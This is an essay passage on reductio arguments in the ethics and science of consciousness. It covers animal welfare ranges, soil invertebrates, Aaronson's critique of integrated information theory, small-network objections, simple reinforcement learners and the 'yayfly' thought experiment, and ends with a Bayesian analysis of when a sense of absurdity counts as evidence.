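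Fischer thinks it is circular to reject the welfare ranges rather than utilitarianism on the grounds that utilitarianism has better support. Part of that support is that utilitarianism fits common moral judgements, and it may fit them only if animals have small welfare ranges. He also argues, much as Barber did about fish, that moral conclusions are the wrong kind of evidence about welfare ranges. It would be perverse to deny that people are dying of preventable diseases just because admitting it might oblige us to help them.

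Other people find the numbers themselves incredible, regardless of their implications. Fischer answers that their intuitions are uncalibrated. Nobody has been able to check a guess about how a chicken's worst pain compares with a human's, whereas forecasters can compare their predictions with what happened. People may also confuse the variety of an animal's feelings with their intensity. Humans can grieve for a friend and chickens perhaps cannot, but grief need not hurt more at any given moment than a broken leg. Fischer cites an experiment in which psychologists described a marsupial from Papua New Guinea and told some participants that people there hunted it for food. Those participants judged it less likely to be able to suffer.

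He adds that hedonists should not be surprised if welfare ranges are similar. A sophisticated brain might distinguish 99 grades of pain where a simple one distinguishes three, without its worst pain being any worse. An animal that cannot reason about future dangers might also need stronger pain to learn to avoid them.

This is a good defence against people who reject the figures because of what accepting them would require, but it is weaker against people who doubt the method, because the method is uncalibrated too. Fischer says there is no independent way to check whether the estimates are accurate.

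### What a strange result can reveal

Fischer himself finds it implausible that bees have larger welfare ranges than salmon. He let the result stand because he was worried about bias in favour of vertebrates, the two ranges overlapped a great deal, and he knew of no adjustment that would not be arbitrary. A commenter then suggested that most of the result came from one input, the probability that salmon are sentient. The team had no earlier estimate for salmon, so it had used the one for crabs, which gave salmon an average probability of 0.45, slightly below bees. If salmon were given the chicken's probability of 0.88, their mean welfare range would rise from 0.14 to about 0.26, well above the bees' 0.15.

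Here the strange result was a good reason to look for a mistake, and readers can see that crabs are a poor guide to salmon whatever they think about bees.

Critics can treat the project's larger choices in the same way. One such choice is to record traits only as present or absent, so a chicken's care for its chicks counts as much as a human's care for a child. Fischer accepts that this is crude, but sees no way to grade such traits without building in a bias towards humans.

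Another choice is to average the models with equal weights. When models differ by orders of magnitude, the highest estimates largely determine the average. If one of nine models gives an animal 0.5 and the others give it 0.001, the average is 0.056. For the same reason, the neuron model can lower an animal's average by at most a ninth, however few neurons the animal has.

In 2023 the team left out an "equality model", which gives every sentient animal the same welfare range as a human, because critics could say it biased the results in favour of animals. The book includes the model with a weight of 10 percent, so no sentient animal's average welfare range can fall below 0.1 of a human's. A person who finds 0.1 absurd for some very simple animal has a fair complaint, because that minimum comes from the researchers' doubts about which model is right rather than from what they know about the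 animal. Fischer could answer that anyone who gives the equality model a 10 percent chance of being right has to accept the minimum. The critic should then explain why the model's chance of being right is lower.

The objection that the project should have relied on neuron counts is insufficient. Fischer doubts that neuron counts track the intensity of feeling, and the results depend heavily on how one uses them. The blogger Vasco Grilo calculated that if welfare ranges are proportional to the number of neurons raised to some power, a shrimp's welfare range equals a human's when the power is 0 and is a trillionth of a human's when the power is 2.

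Researchers' prior views may also bias these estimates. Jeff Kaufman, in *Weighing Animal Worth*, suspects that people rarely study the moral weight of animals in depth unless they already think it is unusually high. Fischer, who had spent much of the previous 12 years on animal issues, has admitted that he is not above motivated reasoning. This is a reason to trust all the judgement calls a little less, but it does not show which of them are wrong.

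### Counting minds inside a brain

Another reductio starts from neuron counts. A bee has roughly 900,000 neurons, so a human brain has enough for about 95,000 bees. If 900,000 neurons can support a mind that counts for 0.071 of a human, perhaps a human brain contains 95,000 such minds, which would together count for about 6,800 humans. Most people would find this absurd, and might conclude that a bee cannot count for so much. Others have accepted something like it, and argued that humans therefore matter far more than the welfare ranges suggest.

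Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, set out the argument behind this.

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone.
2. If a part would be conscious alone, it is also conscious inside a larger conscious system.
3. So some parts of a brain are conscious.

The second premise draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the people of China use radios to do the work of a brain's neurons. If the whole system had a mind, the billion people in it would still be conscious themselves.

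Even someone who doubts both premises can arrive at a large expected number of minds. Suppose a human brain contains 400 chicken-sized minds if both premises are true, and one mind otherwise. With an independent credence of 0.2 in each premise, the expected number of minds is 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17. If the person also has a credence of 0.2 that the parts can be as small as the smallest insect brains, with 10,000 neurons, the expected number is about 69,000.

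Fischer and colleagues argue that this would do little to restore the priority of humans. Chickens would have conscious parts as well, about 180 each on the last set of figures, so a human would count only as much as about 390 chickens. By several estimates, campaigns to get hens out of cages do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities if chickens and humans count equally, so the campaigns would still do more good per dollar. The theories on which small parts of brains are conscious also make it more likely that very small animals are conscious, such as the 1.5 to 2.5 million mites that live on the average human body.

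They also assign the argument a very low probability. Scientists have found patterns of brain activity that accompany people's reports of being conscious, but it does not follow that everything with such a pattern is conscious, including a part of a brain that cannot report anything. Functionalists think a state counts as mental because of what it does, which requires the right connections to senses, behaviour and other states. A piece of human brain the size of a fruit fly's brain is very unlikely to be organised like the fly's, because it evolved to do one small part of a human's thinking rather than to run a whole animal.

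That reply also works against the reductio about bees. The case for their moral weight rests mainly on what whole bees can do, such as learning and remembering, and a bee-sized piece of human brain does not behave as a bee does.

The philosopher Luke Roelofs agrees that the hypothesis is not well established, but thinks the brain's two hemispheres are a more promising case, because showing that one hemisphere can be conscious alone doesn't require theory. Roelofs adds that if conscious parts can overlap, there may be no definite number of them. According to Rethink Priorities, the author was inclined, in a companion study, to give a credence of up to 0.1 to the idea that people have more than one mind after surgeons disconnect their hemispheres.

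Fischer and colleagues recommend not acting on the hypothesis for now. They think credences in it are low and fragile, and that someone could invent an opposite theory in which animals with small brains feel pain most intensely because they have no other abilities to dull it. Multiplying such credences by huge numbers could lead donors to switch back and forth between incompatible projects.

### Worms, mites and springtails

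Grilo (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*, extended Rethink Priorities' figures to the most numerous animals on land. He put the number of nematodes in the soil at about 4.9 × 10²⁰, and the number of mites and springtails, which are tiny insect-like creatures, at nearly 10¹⁹. Because farming changes how many of these animals live on a piece of land, Grilo compared several charities' effects on soil animals with their effects on the people or animals they are trying to help. In the table, a minus sign means the charity harms the soil animals.

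| Intervention | Effect on soil animals, compared with the benefit to those it aims to help |
|---|---|
| GiveWell's top charities, which save lives in poor countries | 90,300 times |
| Campaigns for better treatment of chickens raised for meat | 458 times |
| Campaigns for cage-free eggs | 29 times |
| Veganuary, which encourages people to try a vegan diet | −3,690 times |
| School Plates, which promotes plant-based school meals | −5,590 times |

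He also calculated that a dollar spent on beef does three times as much good as a dollar given to cage-free campaigns. Ideally, the buyer would throw the beef away, because anyone who ate it would buy less beef themselves.

GiveWell's charities extend the lives of people in low-income countries, each of whom uses about 8,700 square metres of farmland. Grilo assumed that farmers would clear this land from tropical grassland, which has about 1.7 million more soil animals per square metre than cropland does. If the animals' lives are bad, it is good that fewer of them exist. On his figures, each extra year of human life prevents animal suffering equal in size to the welfare in 71,000 years of healthy human life.

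The weights used for this are very rough. Rethink Priorities had not estimated welfare ranges for these animals, so Grilo scaled down its figure for silkworms using two formulas based on neuron counts. The formulas gave nematodes weights that differed by a factor of about 270, and he chose a value in between, about seven millionths of a human's.

Whether the effect is good or bad is even less certain. Grilo asked the AI model Gemini how well the animals' lives go, and it gave negative figures for all three groups. He then put the chance that nematodes have bad lives at only 58.7 percent. A commenter, Toby Crisford, asked ChatGPT the same question and got three positive answers, which would reverse every sign in the table. It is also unclear whether farmland always has fewer soil animals than the land it replaces. Michael St. Jules, who co-wrote the study of conscious subsystems, pointed out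 that even if it does, pesticides might cause deaths so much worse than natural ones that farming increases suffering overall.

Grilo answers that an uncertain effect can still be large. Suppose a charity is certain to give farmed animals the equivalent of one healthy human year, but has a 30 percent chance of taking 1,000 such years from soil animals and a 20 percent chance of giving them 1,000. The expected effect on soil animals is a loss of 100 years, so the charity does more harm than good in expectation.

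### Replies to the soil estimates

Crisford called the extreme sensitivity to such uncertain figures "a strong reductio ad absurdum argument" against this way of making decisions. He feared that each new piece of information would swing us between wanting to destroy all nature and wanting to destroy all humans. Grilo replied that neither was a real option, and that he was only recommending saving human lives cheaply, which is not absurd. But Crisford objected to how easily the recommendation could reverse, and that objection applies however sensible the current recommendation sounds.

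St. Jules suggested using a range of probabilities, such as 40 to 70 percent, instead of a single figure like 55 percent. If the range allows for both good and bad lives, a cautious person might avoid projects that greatly change the number of soil animals, or pair projects that increase it with others that reduce it. He still thought Grilo was right to draw attention to effects that most charities ignore without giving a reason.

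Grilo (2025), in *Debate*, asked organisations that use Rethink Priorities' figures to consider soil animals or explain why they do not. Fischer replied that his team built its models for animals with good evidence of sentience, and that nobody should apply them to nematodes. Duffy also disowned the team's estimate that nematodes have a 6.8 percent chance of being sentient. The figure came largely from her offhand reading of a colleague's "probably not sentient" as 10 to 35 percent, while two other estimates were below 1 or 2 percent. She now thinks the chance is much closer to zero, so low that acting on it would be Pascal's mugging.

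Grilo asked why the method should then apply to silkworms, whose estimated chance of sentience was only 8.2 percent. Duffy answered that Fischer had thought of adult insects as the limit and had included larvae only to see what the models implied. The answer is reasonable, but it means people should not have relied on the published silkworm figure that Grilo started from.

Another commenter, Nick Laing, argued that the method gives a fairly high score to any creature that avoids harmful things. Fischer replied that if a nematode has a 0.5 percent chance of being sentient and probably has five traits out of 80, its welfare range is about 0.005 × 0.875 × 5/80, or 0.00027. He did not think this was high. But it is about 40 times Grilo's figure, so using it would make the problem worse, given the number of nematodes.

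Laing puts the chance that such tiny creatures are sentient below one in 10,000 and ignores it. He said he would not consider the argument a mugging if he believed the figure of about 7 percent. As with bacteria, a lower probability is unlikely to be enough for someone who maximises expected value, because Grilo's total for GiveWell's charities would have to fall by a factor of about 90,000 before the people they save mattered more than the soil animals. The equivalent factor for cage-free campaigns is 29.

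Grilo no longer recommends changing how people use land for the sake of soil animals. According to *Soil invertebrates*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, he still thinks effects on these animals may determine whether a charity does good overall, but he would rather fund research into what makes their lives better or worse.

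## Simple software and small networks

Critics of theories of consciousness often argue much as Laing did about Rethink Priorities' method, that something very simple scores too well.

1. According to the theory, anything that meets certain conditions is conscious.
2. Some trivially simple system meets those conditions.
3. That system is not conscious.
4. So the theory is false.

The conclusion meant to be absurd is that the simple system is conscious. This is not a moral claim, so the objections to using moral verdicts as evidence about facts do not apply. But no experiment can show that a simple system feels nothing, so the third premise needs some other support.

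### Aaronson's counterexample

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to how thoroughly the parts of a system affect one another. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this, and a system with more Φ is supposed to be more conscious. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2014) sets out a version of the measure and argues that it gives absurd results.

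To calculate Φ, one divides the system into two parts, A and B. One fixes the present state of B, sets the state of A at random, and works out how much the next state of B varies as a result. That variation, in bits, is the information that passes from A to B. One then does the same in the other direction and adds the two figures. Φ is the total for the division across which the least information passes, after allowing for the sizes of the parts.

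Suppose two cells each contain a 0 or a 1. If each takes the other's value at every step, one bit passes each way and Φ is 2. If each keeps its own value, nothing passes and Φ is 0.

Aaronson's counterexample is a system that stores a long list of numbers. At each step, it treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at a series of points. Every part of the new list depends as heavily as possible on every part of the old one, so the system can't be divided into weakly connected parts. Φ can then equal half of the information the system holds. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, which Aaronson thinks existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for a human brain. The system only evaluates a polynomial, as a DVD player does when it corrects errors on a disc.

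Aaronson had to adjust the example to get a definite score. In the simplest version, every division ties for weakest, and the definition does not specify which one to use. He broke the tie by making half of the new numbers copies of the other half. This reduced the mixing in the system but gave it a very high score, which he took as a sign that the measure was fragile.

Aaronson considers the objection that Φ might be small if calculated for a real machine's logic gates, each of which has only a few wires. He replies that engineers know how to build sparse networks that still mix information very well. In an expander graph, each gate may have only three wires, but any group of gates on one side connects to a larger group on the other. Feeding the output back in as the next input would add a feedback loop.

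Tononi had already accepted that a thermostat is very slightly conscious. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, consider it a strength of the theory that it supports the intuition that some very simple systems may have a little consciousness. Aaronson says this much would be fine. In a later post, *Integrated Information Theory*, he objects to the theory's "seemingly arbitrary and selective panpsychism" (panpsychism is the view that everything is conscious to some extent). He cannot accept that a device that does nothing intelligent could be far more conscious than a person.

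### Why a theory must get the clear cases right

Aaronson judges the theory by whether it solves what he calls the Pretty-Hard Problem of determining which physical systems are conscious. He does not require it to explain why consciousness exists. Since nobody can detect consciousness from outside, he thinks the only available test is whether the theory agrees with common sense in clear cases. A theory that passed could then help us judge whether octopuses, fetuses and AI systems are conscious.

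A commenter objected that quantum mechanics and relativity are not intuitive either. Aaronson answered that physicists had checked that both theories gave familiar results for ordinary objects at ordinary speeds. He added that if a theory of consciousness implied that a bag of Cheetos was conscious and people were not, he would not care what it implied about frogs.

He later compared the theory to a new thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. We would conclude that the thermometer was measuring something other than heat, because by "heat" we mean, among other things, whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Similarly, he thinks part of what we mean by "consciousness" is something that people have more of than DVD players.

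The analogy with heat is good, but it supports some verdicts better than others. People fixed the meaning of "heat" with many examples, and science could have corrected a few of them without changing the subject, just as it corrected the old belief that whales are fish. A theory that implies people are unconscious would clearly be about something other than consciousness. It is less clear that a theory changes the subject if it is right about people, dogs and rocks but has surprising implications for huge networks of logic gates, which hardly anyone had considered before.

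Aaronson also makes a point that does not depend on the meaning of the word. He says people tend to assume that no simple process could integrate information across a whole system, and that this assumption is mathematically false. Anyone who was drawn to the theory partly because they thought only brains and similar things would score highly should therefore become less confident in it, even if they have no firm opinion about whether the polynomial system is conscious.

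### Tononi's conscious grid

Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the conclusion and strengthened it, saying that even an ordinary square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. An XOR gate is a very simple component that outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match.

A grid can have a high Φ because dividing it severs many connections. Cutting a line of gates in half severs only one connection, however long the line is, so its Φ stays tiny. Cutting a square grid of a million gates in half severs about a thousand. A grid's Φ therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, without limit. If a brain had a Φ of a billion, a grid of around a billion billion gates would match it.

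Tononi argued that common sense was no guide, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He thought a theory should instead start from features of experience that everyone can recognise, such as its unity, and work out what a physical system must be like to have them. Aaronson answered that he was much more confident that he was conscious and his toaster was not than he was of Tononi's principles. This is a Moorean shift, and like Moore's it leaves open which principle is wrong. Aaronson also doubted that the principles lead to Φ. He could find no derivation of it in the papers he had read, and the definition of Φ had changed from one version of the theory to the next.

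Tononi's best evidence was the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex. People who lose it remain conscious. His theory explains this, because the cerebellum consists of modules with few connections between them. Aaronson thought Tononi was applying a double standard. He argued that if we may not assume a grid is unconscious, we may not assume the cerebellum is either, because it might have a separate consciousness that disappears unnoticed when a surgeon removes the cerebellum.

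Aaronson is right that the two cases need the same standard, but the cerebellum still provides some evidence. Patients can report that their experience has hardly changed, so we know that the cerebellum contributes little to the experience they report. This supports the theory as an account of which parts of a human brain matter to a person's consciousness, but not the much larger claim that integrated information is consciousness wherever it occurs. Only that claim implies that the grid is conscious.

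Tononi also tried to make the conclusion less strange. When we look at a blank wall, he said, we are aware of many places and of which are near, far, left or right of each other. He argued that some physical mechanism must account for this structure, and that a grid has the right sort of organisation. Aaronson replied that a rope has structure too, with every point to the left or right of every other, yet the theory implies that a line of gates is unconscious. He added that a person may have an experience when seeing a wall even if the wall itself has none.

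The grid has since become more important to the theory. Albantakis (2025), who works on the theory with Tononi, writes in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that its supporters now use grids to explain why space feels extended, and chains of one-way grids to explain why time seems to flow. They could not easily declare grids unconscious without giving up these explanations.

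Others deny that a high Φ is enough for consciousness. *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021) argues that Φ measures how effectively a network passes information around as a whole, and that Tononi was wrong to identify this with consciousness. Aaronson allows that a high Φ might be one necessary condition among several. In *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, a response published after a workshop on the theory, Horgan asks instead what it could mean for a grid to have a greater "amount" of consciousness than a person. If nobody can say, it is unclear what Tononi has accepted.

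### The charge of pseudoscience

Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported that 124 scholars signed an open letter in September 2023 saying the theory should be labeled pseudoscience. Zimmer (2025), in the New York Times, describes the critics' argument that if any system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be conscious to some degree. The critics also complained that a large experiment by the Cogitate Consortium had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. They set out their objections at greater length in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025.

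Tononi and his colleagues answered that the letter had "much fervor and little fact". In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, they argued that the attack revealed a crisis in computational functionalism, the dominant view of the mind, which holds that a system is conscious because of the computations it performs. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined the charge critically and looked for lessons for the whole field.

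A strange implication is poor evidence that a theory is pseudoscience. Aaronson thought the theory was demonstrably wrong, and for that reason ranked it in the top 2 percent of mathematical theories of consciousness, since most of the others were too vague to be wrong. One of the theory's predictions about people, which Albantakis mentions, is that changing the connections between certain neurons should change what a person experiences even if the neurons' activity stays the same. A volunteer can report whether that happens, but a grid can't report whether it experiences anything. The critics' complaint is therefore fair when applied to the claim about grids and plants, but not to everything the theory implies.

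### Networks of a few neurons

Tononi's theory is unusual mainly because it is exact enough for Aaronson to use in calculations. In *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007), Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner claim that nearly every scientific model of consciousness has the same problem, because a handful of neurons can meet the model's conditions for consciousness.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small system that has it |
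|---|---|
| Signals that loop back to where they came from | Two neurons, each connected to the other |
| Neurons firing in step | Three connected neurons |
| Competition that one group of neurons wins and sustains | Seven neurons |
| A loop between perception and action | A thermostat, modelled as two neurons |
| A complex pattern of connections | Nine neurons |

The last case was a response to an earlier measure that Tononi had proposed with Gerald Edelman. That measure gives a high score to a cluster of neurons that has many possible states and only weak connections to the rest of the network. Herzog and colleagues describe three clusters of three neurons, with arbitrarily weak connections between clusters. Each neuron has a great many possible states, each written as a string of 0s and 1s. The three neurons in a cluster agree on the first digit by majority vote, then on each later digit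 in half the time the previous one took. They agree on the whole string within 200 milliseconds, however long it is, so nine neurons can reach a high score.

Many people would respond by adding a condition for consciousness. If the condition is attention, Herzog and colleagues reply that a few more neurons can provide it. Cognition doesn't seem to be enough either, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 faster than most people do and presumably isn't conscious. Size alone has the same problem, since ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three.

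They conclude that the proposed conditions are often "trivially necessary rather than sufficient". For example, consciousness takes a few hundred milliseconds to arise after a stimulus, while a single neuron's response fades much faster. The brain therefore obviously needs loops to sustain the signal, but this doesn't show that loops are enough to produce consciousness.

In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (2020), Doerig, Schurger and Herzog propose tests for theories of consciousness and apply them to 13 influential theories. They want theories to explain cases in which people process the same sort of stimulus sometimes consciously and sometimes unconsciously. If an experimenter flashes an arrow and quickly covers it with another shape, people may not see the arrow, but it still speeds up their response to a second arrow pointing the same way. If the covering shape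 appears later, they see the first arrow. These clear cases have better support than Aaronson's because they rest on what people report under controlled conditions, but they don't establish whether a small network is conscious.

Explaining one such case is also not enough. When each eye sees a different picture, people are aware of only one at a time, and their awareness switches between the two every few seconds. A model with six neurons can account for this switching, but Doerig and colleagues call it a model of that effect and not of consciousness.

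### A global workspace in a short program

Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it wins a competition to enter a central system that broadcasts it to the rest of the mind. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) reduces the theory to four conditions. Several modules must work in parallel. Their outputs must compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck, and both the modules and the workspace must influence which outputs enter. The workspace must keep and adjust its contents, partly to make them more coherent. It must then broadcast the results back to enough of the modules.

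A home heating program could do all this in perhaps thirty lines. One module reads the temperature, another the time, and a third a motion detector. Each posts a message with an urgency score. The program gives a bonus to messages related to the one it is already handling, admits the message with the highest total, deletes any stored message that contradicts it, and sends the result to all three modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves describe a five-neuron network that comes close to meeting their conditions, and they think a few more neurons might be enough. They agree that consciousness in such a small system is implausible.

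Higher-order theories look even easier to satisfy. They hold that a mental state is conscious if the mind represents itself as being in that state. A program might store the temperature in one variable and use a second to record that the first represents 19 degrees. Herzog and colleagues thought their argument extended to these theories. A defender can reasonably answer that neither variable is a mental state, because the program does not understand what a temperature is. But then the defender needs an account of what makes something a mental state, and that account has to provide much of the explanation of consciousness.

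Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the small-network objection suggests a further necessary condition, which they call X. They say X should be plausible in itself and have some support from the science of consciousness. It might be the ability to think, to act as an agent, or to distinguish changes one has caused from other changes. A five-neuron network arguably has none of these abilities. But they argue that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, already have them or could easily acquire them. On their view, X can exclude the heating program without excluding more sophisticated AI.

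They also defend the simplicity that causes the problem, on the grounds that scientists prefer simple theories. But if a theory sets only a few simple conditions, a simple system can usually meet them. They drop a condition if it seems that a person could lose the corresponding feature and stay conscious. For example, someone whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would surely stay conscious, so the workspace need not be small. Each condition they drop leaves fewer for a trivial program to satisfy.

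Albantakis thinks that any complete theory must accept that some minimal system is conscious. She calls it unscientific to add a minimum size or a requirement of living tissue just to avoid an uncomfortable result. Her criticism is fair if the new condition explains nothing else. But a theory's supporters may have always regarded their conditions as incomplete. She notes that the scientists who built an early computer model of the global workspace said explicitly that it did not fully describe a conscious workspace.

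This reply makes the theory less useful beyond humans. If the four conditions are necessary but not sufficient, they can show that a system is unconscious but never that it is conscious. Anyone with a credence of 0.1 that the conditions are sufficient must also have a credence of at least 0.1 that the heating program is conscious, provided it meets them. Few people would go that high, so most should give the sufficiency claim a lower credence, and give it less weight when they judge sophisticated AI systems too. Albantakis raises a similar worry about a widely used 2023 list of indicators of consciousness in AI. The list may serve as a broad guide, but it does not settle whether very small systems are conscious.

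Some theorists accept that the small systems are conscious. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) proposes a theory on which any network with the right organisation is conscious, whatever its size, though a small one can represent, learn and do very little. The system must predict its surroundings, estimate future rewards, learn actions, and have sensors and some means of acting on the world, so a simple robot might qualify but a pair of neurons would not.

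If small systems can be conscious, it is unclear how to count them. Herzog and colleagues imagine connecting two separate conscious networks of three neurons each, and ask whether there would then be one mind, still two, or a new one for every loop. Albantakis asks the same about a large workspace that contains smaller ones. Integrated information theory has a rule for such cases, which is that only the system whose integrated information is at a maximum is conscious.

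The theory also gives very different results for software, because it holds that consciousness depends on how a machine's physical parts affect one another, not on what the machine computes. Albantakis describes a study in which a simplified computer simulated a small integrated system but had a very different causal structure from that system. The theory therefore implies that a useless grid can be conscious while a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer need not be. Functionalists find this absurd, but their own view, unlike this one, requires them to explain why the heating program feels nothing.

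### From consciousness to moral status

None of these theories directly implies that switching anything off is wrong. If Tononi's grid is conscious, its experience may be something like that of empty space, with nothing good or bad about it, in which case the grid would not be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if everything is conscious and some things have no moral status, consciousness cannot be enough for moral status. An argument about deleting software also needs the premise that the program has something like pleasure or pain.

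Programs that use reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards and punishments, come closer. Tomasik has argued that even the present ones have a very small but nonzero ethical importance, partly because they resemble the way animals learn. A minimal example is a program that chooses between two buttons and keeps an estimate, V, of how good each one is. When it presses a button, it receives a number r, which is positive for a reward and negative for a punishment, and then updates its estimate:

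new V = old V + 0.1 × (r − old V)

If V starts at 0 for both buttons and the first press brings a punishment of −10, V for that button falls to −1 and the program tries the other button next. In a loose sense, the program has learned to avoid something bad.

Someone might treat this as a reductio of the claim that learning from punishment is enough for suffering, but Tomasik's position does not depend on that claim. He thinks sentience comes in degrees, so he can give the program a tiny moral weight, as he does with bacteria. He also argues that people who think consciousness is all-or-nothing should still allow a small chance that such programs have experiences that matter.

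Small weights can add up, but it is harder to decide what to count in software than in bacteria, where biologists can count cells. One might count programs, running copies or individual updates, and the totals could differ by many orders of magnitude. Suppose each running copy had an expected weight of a trillionth of a human. If a company ran a trillion identical copies, their total expected weight would equal one human's if each copy counts separately, but only a trillionth of that if identical copies count as one.

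### The happy flies

The number of copies matters less if a single program could feel enough. In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), Schwitzgebel discusses the yayfly, a gnat in Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*. A character has bred it so that its brain floods itself with pleasure chemicals. Billions hatch every day. The adults have no mouths and cannot avoid predators. They lay their eggs, fly towards the horizon in intense joy for a few hours, and die.

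Schwitzgebel supposes that yayflies have only a 0.1 percent chance of being sentient and that, if they are, each enjoys a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. He also supposes that the resources needed to keep one person alive for a day could produce a hundred million flies, which would weigh about as much as a heavy adult. Over a human life of 100,000 days, those resources would produce 10¹³ flies. Their expected pleasure is 0.001 × 10¹³ × 0.000001, or 10,000 human lifetimes' worth, though Schwitzgebel gives the answer as 1,000. Classical utilitarianism then favours producing the flies, and he invites anyone who finds this wrong to consider that the theory may be mistaken.

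An anonymous commenter replied that rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to avoid the conclusion, which is also a problem for anyone who thinks that pleasure is good for whoever has it, that promoting welfare is very important, and that more welfare is better. The commenter is right about the value of the flies, but a person can hold all three views and still think that other duties come first. Another commenter wondered how the case looks to people who restrict aggregation. Such people can say that no number of flies, each with so little pleasure, outweighs a human life.

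That defence fails against the novel's next idea. Another character suggests that one could model a yayfly on a computer and multiply the intensity of its pleasure by 10⁴⁸. If an ordinary yayfly enjoys a millionth of a human lifetime's pleasure, this one would enjoy 10⁴² lifetimes' worth. This case involves only one fly, so it doesn't depend on adding up small benefits to many individuals. A principle that puts the largest individual benefits first would even favour the fly over any number of humans.

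A programmer could turn up a simulated fly's pain as well as its pleasure, so denying that we have any reason to create happy beings, however happy, does not fully answer the argument. Most people who see no duty to create happy beings still see a duty not to create miserable ones.

The weakest premise seems to be that a bigger number in the program means a stronger feeling. Multiplying every reward and punishment in the two-button program by a trillion would increase all its estimates by the same factor. If the program always pressed the button with the higher estimate, it would make the same choices as before, and its organisation would also be unchanged. The numbers have no natural unit, which also caused trouble in the two-envelopes problem, so it is arbitrary to read the larger ones as more intense pain.

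A detailed simulation of an insect's brain is more complicated, because its pleasure signals affect its other processes. But if the programmer changes a number that affects nothing else, there is again no reason to think the feeling has changed. If the number does affect the simulated neurons, multiplying it by 10⁴⁸ would push them far outside anything that happens in a real brain. The simulation would then no longer resemble an insect's brain, and that resemblance was the reason to think it might feel pleasure.

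Someone who thinks that intensity is a further fact, beyond anything a system does, could still say there is a tiny chance that the number is accurate. Even a credence of 10⁻³⁰ would give the fly an expected 10¹² human lifetimes of pleasure, more than all the people who have ever lived. But the number is like the mugger's promises, because a programmer can type a larger one as easily as a smaller one. The larger the number, the less reason there is to believe that it measures a feeling.

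## When a sense of absurdity is evidence

Aaronson rejected a theory of consciousness because it ranked a useless device above a person, and Caplan rejected a moral principle because it condemned swimming pools. Both treated the absurdity of a conclusion as evidence against it. But a feeling of absurdity is evidence against a conclusion only to the extent that people would be more likely to have it if the conclusion were false than if it were true. If people often find true conclusions absurd too, the feeling is weak evidence, however strongly they feel it.

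### Testing the feeling

Two probabilities determine how much the feeling should change someone's mind:

new odds on the conclusion = old odds × P(feeling if the conclusion is true) ÷ P(feeling if it is false)

A tenant adds up her bills and finds that last month's electricity cost £40,000, which strikes her as absurd. If she had used that much electricity, she would be running something like a factory and would know it, so the figure probably wouldn't surprise her. The chance that the figure would seem absurd to her might be 0.1 if it is right and 0.95 if it is wrong. Her sense of absurdity then cuts the odds that the figure is right to about a tenth of what they were, and she should look for a misplaced decimal point.

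Most people also find it absurd to call building a house a grave wrong. Even if it were one because of the insects it kills, people would still need homes, know little about what happens under a bulldozer, and never have heard anyone condemn a builder. The chance that they would find the claim absurd might be 0.8 if it is true and 0.95 if it is false, so their reaction barely changes the odds that it is true.

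| Conclusion | Chance of the feeling if true | Chance of the feeling if false | Odds multiplied by | Credence, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The electricity cost £40,000 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Building a house is a grave wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

The odds rule requires a credence in the conclusion if the target claim is true, and this test helps to set it. Someone might have a credence of 0.9 that insect suffering matters and, leaving aside any sense of absurdity, think that if it does, there is an even chance that building is a grave wrong. Learning that the first claim implies the second would lower their credence in the first to 0.82. Counting their sense of absurdity as weak evidence, with the figures for the house, would lower it further, to 0.80. If that sense were as reliable as the tenant's, their credence would fall to 0.46 instead. The feeling can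 be counted only once, so someone who was already sure that building is fine because the alternative felt absurd can't count it again.

Many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, which makes it odd to ask what people would feel if one were false. We can instead ask how often people find similar claims absurd when they are true, and how often when they are false, much as doctors judge a test by its record. But there is no agreed list of moral truths to check that record against. A person who thinks their feeling is equally likely to resemble the tenant's or the typical house-dweller's should average 0.1 and 0.8. The result is 0.45, so the feeling roughly halves the odds.

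Many people share the reaction to the house argument, but their agreement adds little evidence because people's reactions to insects have common causes. If ten people had the weak reaction independently, their reactions would together cut the odds to about 0.18 of their starting value. With common causes, the tenth person's reaction adds almost nothing to the first.

On the same figures, someone who considers the house conclusion and doesn't find it absurd has stronger evidence than someone who does. The chance of not finding it absurd is 0.2 if the conclusion is true and 0.05 if it is false, so this reaction quadruples the odds that the conclusion is true. This holds only if nothing else explains the reaction. A utilitarian who has defended such conclusions for years would probably not find this one absurd, whether or not it was true.

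### The price of 2,000 birds

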